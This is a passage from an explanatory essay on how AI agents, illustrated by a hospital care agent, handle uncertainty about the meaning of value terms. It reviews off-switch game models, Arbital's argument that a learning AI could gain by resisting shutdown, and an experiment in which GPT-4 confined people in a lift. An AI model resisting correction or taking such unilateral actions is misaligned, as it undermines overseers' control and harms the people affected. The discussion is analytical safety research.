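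An episode also ended if the guardrail blocked every action. A ward has no equivalent to ending an episode. If the agent does nothing, the patient stays in pain and someone else has to take over.

The approach has an advantage when the evidence cannot separate two hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues consider "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm", which make identical predictions as long as the recording works. With a small enough α, both stay in the plausible set, so the agent can avoid even a first act of tampering with the records. Similarly, a care agent could keep both "has agreed" and "has signed the form", and treat only patients who satisfy both.

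### Several priors, and judgements that conflict

Designers who cannot settle on one prior can give the agent several and have it prefer an option only if that option is better under every prior. After the carer's remark, v4 has a probability of 0.161 under the edit-distance prior and 0.427 under the prior based on the hospital's review of old policies. The agent then seeks agreement if the loss from doing so is below 0.161, does not seek it if the loss is above 0.427, and has no preference in between.

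These gaps can lead the agent into a sequence of choices that leaves it worse off. Seeking agreement at a loss of 0.3 and treating without agreement are incomparable, so the agent may switch from the first to the second. It may then switch to seeking agreement at a loss of 0.35, which is 0.05 worse than where it started. Designers can prevent this by forbidding any option that is worse than one the agent has already passed up, but the agent then has to remember its earlier choices.

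Preferences may also have gaps because people's judgements conflict. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain attractive principles together, since the principles form a cycle in which each outcome must be better than the next. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes systems should respond by being uncertain about their goals. He proves two minimum amounts of uncertainty:

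- If the agent may call two outcomes incomparable, it must do so for at least two steps of the cycle. If it left out only one step, the others would imply the missing comparison.
- If the agent assigns probabilities to rankings, then for a cycle of *n* + 1 steps it must give at least one step a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) or more of being wrong. Every ranking breaks at least one step, so the probabilities of error add up to at least 1.

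Suppose nurses prefer plan X to plan Y because it relieves more pain, Y to Z because it keeps the patient more alert, and Z to X because the patient asked for it. Whichever graded variant is correct will contradict at least one of these judgements, so at least one must be wrong with probability one third or more. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of each does not have a coherent distribution over rankings.

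For agents that assign probabilities to rankings, Eckersley suggests taking the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. This rule avoids the problem of scale, but it doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. The table compares the rules on two versions of the original case, using 0-or-1 scores and a margin of 0.5.

| Rule | Seeking agreement costs 0.3 | The patient refuses |
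|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | treats without agreement | treats anyway |
| Worst case over all variants | seeks agreement | scores every option 0 |
| Conservative concept | seeks agreement | finds no acceptable option |
| Worst case over plausible variants (α = 0.1) | seeks agreement | scores every option 0 |
| Both priors must agree | has no preference | treats anyway |
| Most likely best, by a margin | treats without agreement | treats anyway |

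None of these rules is satisfactory when the patient refuses, because three override the patient and the other three give the agent no way to choose. Whichever rule designers adopt, they have to add an instruction for this case, such as to call a doctor.

### When the agent has no reason left to ask

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain goals will not try to disempower others, except those who probably threaten a wide range of goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a simple model of why uncertainty might have this effect. A robot that does not know how much a human would value an action can take the action, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may switch it off.

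Suppose treating without agreement is worth 1 to the hospital under v0 to v3 and −1 under v4, and doing nothing is worth 0. Treating the patient at once has an expected value of 0.678. If the agent first lets a doctor who knows what the hospital meant veto the treatment, the expected value rises to 0.839. If the doctor is wrong with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.839 − *e*, which beats treating at once only if *e* is below 0.161. The agent defers only while the doctor is less likely to be wrong than the agent would be in treating at once. For example, once it is 95 per cent sure that v4 is false, it will treat at once rather than defer to a doctor who is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

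Later work generalises this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that always deferring can be optimal if the robot's observations add no information about the situation to what the human's observations already contain. A care agent that reads monitors the doctor cannot see does not meet this condition.

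The original model also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about its goal. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* shows what can happen without that assumption. In its example, an AI gives a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and starts to pursue U₁. When it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, it concludes that U₁ is wrong and splits its confidence between U₂ and U₃. Its best compromise would score 0.5 under either, while the programmers, who know which is correct, would score 0.7 without it, so the AI should let them switch it off. But if it could stay on, learn which function was correct by watching the programmers, and then score 0.95, it would do better by resisting.

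Making the programmers' behaviour uninformative does not solve the problem. The AI was willing to be switched off only because it expected the programmers to pursue the correct function, and if they do, it can learn from watching them. If the AI could not learn from any observation which function is correct, it would in effect have a fixed goal. It would also resist changes to its prior, just as an agent with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal. An AI that can foresee the end of its learning has these incentives from the start.

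Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the resulting dispute between MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. CHAI's preferred approach relies on uncertainty about human preferences. The article's example is an AI that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and uncertain only about the colour. A care agent whose list omits company is in a similar position, however many questions it asks about agreement and alertness.

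Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the fault lies in the prior. If the correct concept is on the list and the agent reads the evidence correctly, then once it has finished learning it will do what the hospital meant, and switching it off would be a loss by the hospital's own standard. Requiring it to keep deferring, they argue, would make it ignore what it knows. Critics answer that designers want an off switch precisely because they may have got the prior wrong.

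Each side is right about a different kind of agent. The defenders describe an agent with a sound list of variants and a sound model of its teachers. Given the earlier difficulties with both, a hospital has little reason to assume that it has built such an agent. Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off, so uncertainty can keep an agent cautious in the meantime. That is plausible for rare cases, where evidence accumulates slowly, but less so for common ones. If a question counts as a loss of 0.01 to the hospital and concerns one patient, the agent stops asking about agreement once the probability of v4 falls to about 1 per cent, which can happen after two or three consistent labels.

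A catch-all hypothesis keeps the agent asking for longer, but the agent still eventually stops, because it asks only when it expects an answer to change what it does. The hospital therefore needs a way to stop or correct the agent that does not depend on how much the agent values an answer. The hospital can also record that value over time. If it falls to nearly zero while staff are still correcting the agent's decisions, the list of variants or the model of the staff is probably wrong.

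## Measuring this uncertainty in present AI systems

Most present AI agents run on a *language model*, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Such an agent has no stored list of variants with their probabilities. If a hospital wrote "keep the patients well cared for" into the agent's instructions, the agent would act on a reading of the phrase that nobody had written down. Researchers can still observe whether the agent asks for clarification when an instruction is incomplete, how much its readings vary, what probabilities it reports, and what distinctions can be found in its internal activity.

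### Agents that ask about incomplete requests

The simplest method is to have the agent rate its own doubt about the request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a scale on which 0 means that the request specifies everything, 0.5 that it leaves open a choice the user probably cares about, and 1 that critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if its rating is 0.5 or above. It rates its confidence in its next action separately, so that difficulty with the task isn't mistaken for an unclear request. The agent never lists possible interpretations of the request, so it has nothing to assign probabilities to. It sees its earlier ratings at each step, but no rule specifies how to update them.

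Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing a detail such as a colour or an object from half of the tasks. The F1 score below combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks it asked about. The first three rows are averages over the five models, and the last is simple arithmetic.

| Method | Shopping | Household |
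|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking about every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate rating is a clear improvement on a single confidence score, but on the shopping tasks it does worse than asking every time. Results also varied greatly between models: given the same instructions, GPT-5.1 asked a question in about 11 per cent of the incomplete shopping tasks and GLM-4.7 in about 83 per cent. Across all the tasks in the study, including standard ones with nothing removed, the success rate fell from 28.6 per cent with one confidence score to 27.0 per cent with the separate rating. Matsnev attributes the fall to the models spending part of their reasoning on the rating.

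Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, come closer to a set of variants, because their agent writes out several interpretations. At each step it does the following:

1. It samples five interpretations of the user's goal, each without seeing the others.
2. It proposes up to four actions under each interpretation and pools them.
3. It calculates how probable each pooled action is under each interpretation.
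4. It averages the five distributions with equal weight.

The entropy *H* of a distribution measures how spread out it is, and is zero when one action is certain. If *p*ₖ is the distribution over actions under interpretation *k* and *p̄* is the average of all *K* of them, the agent's total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \Big[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)\Big] + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

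The part in brackets is the disagreement between interpretations. If it exceeds 0.25, the agent asks the user. The last part is the doubt that remains within each interpretation. If only that part exceeds its threshold of 0.20, the agent checks the facts. If neither part exceeds its threshold, the agent acts.

Suppose a care agent of this kind has a patient who is awake and in pain. If three of its five interpretations definitely call for a painkiller and two definitely call for getting the patient's agreement first, the disagreement is 0.67 and the agent asks the hospital. If each of the five is evenly split between two painkillers because the agent hasn't checked the patient's allergies, the disagreement is zero and the remaining doubt is 0.69, so the agent checks the records.

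Li and colleagues tested the method on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks, using a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent and training a second model to write the questions. The average success rate was 17.40 per cent for the plain agent, 23.60 per cent for the best earlier method and 28.17 per cent for theirs. An agent that could only ask the user reached 25.15 per cent, and one that could only check facts reached 22.85 per cent. An agent that could do both, but was simply prompted to choose between them, reached 25.75 per cent, so calculating the disagreement accounts for about 2.4 points of the gain. They also analysed 19,022 uncertain steps from such tasks and found that only 10.9 per cent concerned something the user alone could supply.

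The robot in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* keeps its hypotheses as text. GPT-5.1 writes a record of what is confirmed, suspected, ruled out and still unclear, and rewrites it after each observation. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the robot may broaden the search to "backpack" and then "bag", which resembles dropping a condition. The record replaces the joint belief, which required too much computation, and attaches no probabilities to the hypotheses.

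The robot attempted 15 tasks in real buildings and outdoors, such as finding the barrel with hazardous contents without being told what counted as a hazard. It succeeded in 13. A version with step-by-step instructions succeeded in 14, and one that planned once and never revised its plan succeeded in 3. Each task ran only once, so the difference between 13 and 14 means little, but the gap between 13 and 3 is strong evidence that revising hypotheses helps. The robot did not use Bayesian revision, so these results are not evidence for it. One of the robot's failures was a mistake about meaning. When asked for something to carry a robot outside, it suggested a packing box instead of a cart.

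### How sampled interpretations differ from variants

Sampling several interpretations is roughly like mutating a definition, because both give the agent alternatives to compare and show where those alternatives call for different actions. As with the value of information, only disagreements that affect the next action matter.

The likeness is weaker for probabilities. How often a model produces a reading depends on its training, the wording of the prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how often it picks less probable words. If two readings differ in a single word and appear 80 and 20 per cent of the time at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes those figures to about 94 and 6 per cent. A programmer who lowered the temperature to get tidier text would therefore change the "prior" on v4 without learning anything about the hospital.

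Small samples also miss readings. If the model produces v4 one time in eight, five samples will omit it about half the time. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that models tend to settle on one reading of a contested concept. It cites research in which models gave only a small set of generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech", while rarer but reasonable readings practically disappeared. Taking more samples would not recover a reading that the model almost never produces, whereas a mutation program lists v4 however unusual it is.

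Li and colleagues' agent does not use a likelihood either. When the user answers a question, the agent samples five new interpretations from the conversation, which now includes the answer, and again weights them equally. An interpretation that the answer excludes will probably stop appearing, but nothing ensures that the relative weights of the others follow Bayes' rule.

All three studies concern what a user wants from one task. This is fairly close to the care agent's question if the agent is trying to work out what the hospital intended, because the hospital is then a kind of user. It is much further from doubt about the system's own values. For example, an agent that asks which shirt to buy can still be acting on a fixed and mistaken idea of what serving the customer means.

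### Value terms in written principles

Some developers put value terms into the principles that shape a model's behaviour. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, a model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle, and the developers train a model on those judgements. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model applying "minimise harm" might count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm too, and might switch unpredictably between these readings. They gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid harming people or letting them come to harm. After receiving news of a virus lockdown, the model locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later released them because further confinement risked doing more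 harm than good.

He et al. measured how much a panel of interpreters disagreed about whether rules applied in 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules significantly reduced the disagreement, as did telling the interpreters which method of interpretation to use. But the panel's disagreement doesn't measure any one member's uncertainty, since each may be certain of a different reading. Rewriting a rule to cover only physical harm could also make the panel unanimous on a reading that the rule's writers never intended.

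*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Constitutional AI leaves the meaning of its principles vague, and recommends adding human decisions about a diverse set of cases. These decisions would provide the labelled examples needed for a prior over variant concepts, but training a model on them would not by itself produce a probability for each variant.

### Probing a concept inside a model

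Another approach examines a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while processing an input. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether the activations distinguish cases of a concept from other cases. An ordinary probe draws one boundary between the two. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) proposed inferring a probability distribution over possible boundaries.

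Their probe starts with a prior over *g*, the probability that the concept applies to an input. Each labelled example shifts *g* mainly for inputs with similar activations. The average of *g* can be 0.5 for two reasons. With no examples nearby, the prior may put most of its weight near 0 and 1, which means the answer is probably definite but unknown. The weight gathers around 0.5 when there are many conflicting labels nearby, which means the concept is fuzzy there.

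The researchers illustrate this with olives. About 60 per cent of people say that an olive is a fruit, and more examples of fruit would not settle the matter. But someone who has seen one olive in a martini glass, and heard it called a "blicket", simply has too little evidence to know whether an olive on a tree is a blicket. The probe gave these results for an image model:

| Measure | Olive as "fruit" | Olive on a tree as "blicket" |
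|---|---|---|
| Average of *g* | 57% | 91% |
| Knowledge of *g* (negative entropy of its distribution) | 2.3 | 0.49 |
| Fuzziness (expected entropy of the label, given *g*) | 0.63 | 0.22 |

In a further test on artificial images, Wang and colleagues flipped known proportions of the labels. Their probe's estimates followed the true proportions much more closely than those of an ensemble of 100 ordinary probes. A care agent could use the same distinction between knowledge and fuzziness. A drowsy patient should score high on both, and the first patient it sees on a ventilator should score low on knowledge.

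However, the distribution describes the probe's uncertainty, not necessarily the model's. It shows which boundaries fit the experimenter's labels, but the model may use none of them when it acts. The measure of fuzziness also doesn't separate disagreement between nurses from indecision within each nurse. If half the nurses definitely mean v0 and the other half v4, the labels for patients who haven't agreed to treatment will conflict, just as they would if every nurse were undecided.

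Later work has mostly studied whether a model's answers are right. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits Bayesian linear models to language models' activations to predict whether an answer is correct. Non-Bayesian versions also beat the standard baseline, so the improvement doesn't depend on using Bayesian methods. Probes can also fail on new topics. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a probe trained on factual claims from biographies scored 76 on other biographies but averaged only 57 on subjects such as books and cities (50 is chance).

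*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains probes to predict how divided people are over multiple-choice questions, so it is more relevant when the target is community usage. Researchers could use a similar probe to look for signs that a model represents nurses' disagreement about "well cared for", but this would not show which reading the model itself follows.

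### A direct test

A more direct test would ask a model for every quantity in Bayes' rule and check whether they fit together:

1. Name the hospital whose phrase the model has to interpret, and describe v0 to v4 by the patients they include, along with "something else".
2. Ask for the probability of each reading. These figures are the prior.
3. In separate conversations, tell the model that one reading is correct and ask how probable a particular remark from a nurse would then be. These figures are the likelihoods.
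4. In a new conversation, report the remark and ask for the probabilities again.
5. Calculate the posterior from the model's own prior and likelihoods, and compare it with the one the model gave.

Suppose the model gives the edit-distance prior and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 for the remark that a sedated patient is not well cared for.

| | v0 | v1 | Odds of v0 to v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.125 | 4 |
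| Posterior by Bayes' rule | 0.643 | 0.018 | 36 |
| Posterior the model gives | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |

The odds should have risen ninefold but only tripled, so the model made half the required change on a logarithmic scale. The odds of v0 to v4 should not have changed.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test on a contested value term. The closest is *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), which derived priors, likelihoods and posteriors from the probabilities that models assigned to pieces of text. For example, it compared the probabilities of "My favourite author is William Shakespeare" and the same sentence about Jane Austen, before and after the speaker mentions a preference for social observers. Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the models' updates and those Bayes' rule requires ranged from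 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters.

All the models changed their probabilities too little. Even in the Qwen model, the observed change rose by only 0.48 for each unit of required change on the logarithmic scale. At that rate, evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 would multiply them by about 2.9. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because their pieces of evidence were much less probable as text than the names. They also caution against extending the results to larger models or to models with further training, a group that includes most models people now use as agents.

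Choosing which probabilities to compare is difficult. *BASIL* (2025) defines a model's belief as the probability it states when asked, whereas Imran and colleagues use the probabilities it assigns to words. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the two as separate sources of data. According to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), word probabilities can reveal judgements that a model doesn't reliably report, but they also change with the labels and order of the options. The test should therefore collect both kinds of probability and average each over several wordings and reversed orders. If v4 gets a probability of 0.1 when listed last and 0.4 when listed first, the model has no stable prior to test.

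The evidence also has to be inconclusive. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one experiment, 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 per cent of Claude's were infinite, because the models treated the evidence as impossible under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires certainty, so a model can pass without weighing the evidence against its prior. Some of the remarks should also be irrelevant or count against the favoured reading, because *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models handled supporting evidence as Bayesian theory requires, but not contrary or irrelevant evidence.

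A model could get a perfect score by doing Bayesian arithmetic it learned from textbooks, without using the probabilities in its decisions. Researchers could check by giving it treatment decisions in which seeking the patient's agreement reduces utility by different amounts. A model that gives v4 a probability of 0.16 and maximises expected utility should seek agreement when doing so reduces utility by 0.05, but not when it reduces utility by 0.30. If the model makes the same choice in both cases, it is not using the 0.16 to decide.

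Researchers could adapt the test to a term in the model's own principles, such as "harm", by using statements from its developers as evidence. They would then have to distinguish whether the model is learning what its developers meant or adopting a new value. One check is to present two developers' conflicting statements in both orders, with the same information each time about who made each statement and when. If the final probabilities depend on the order of presentation, the model is not just learning about a meaning that was already fixed.
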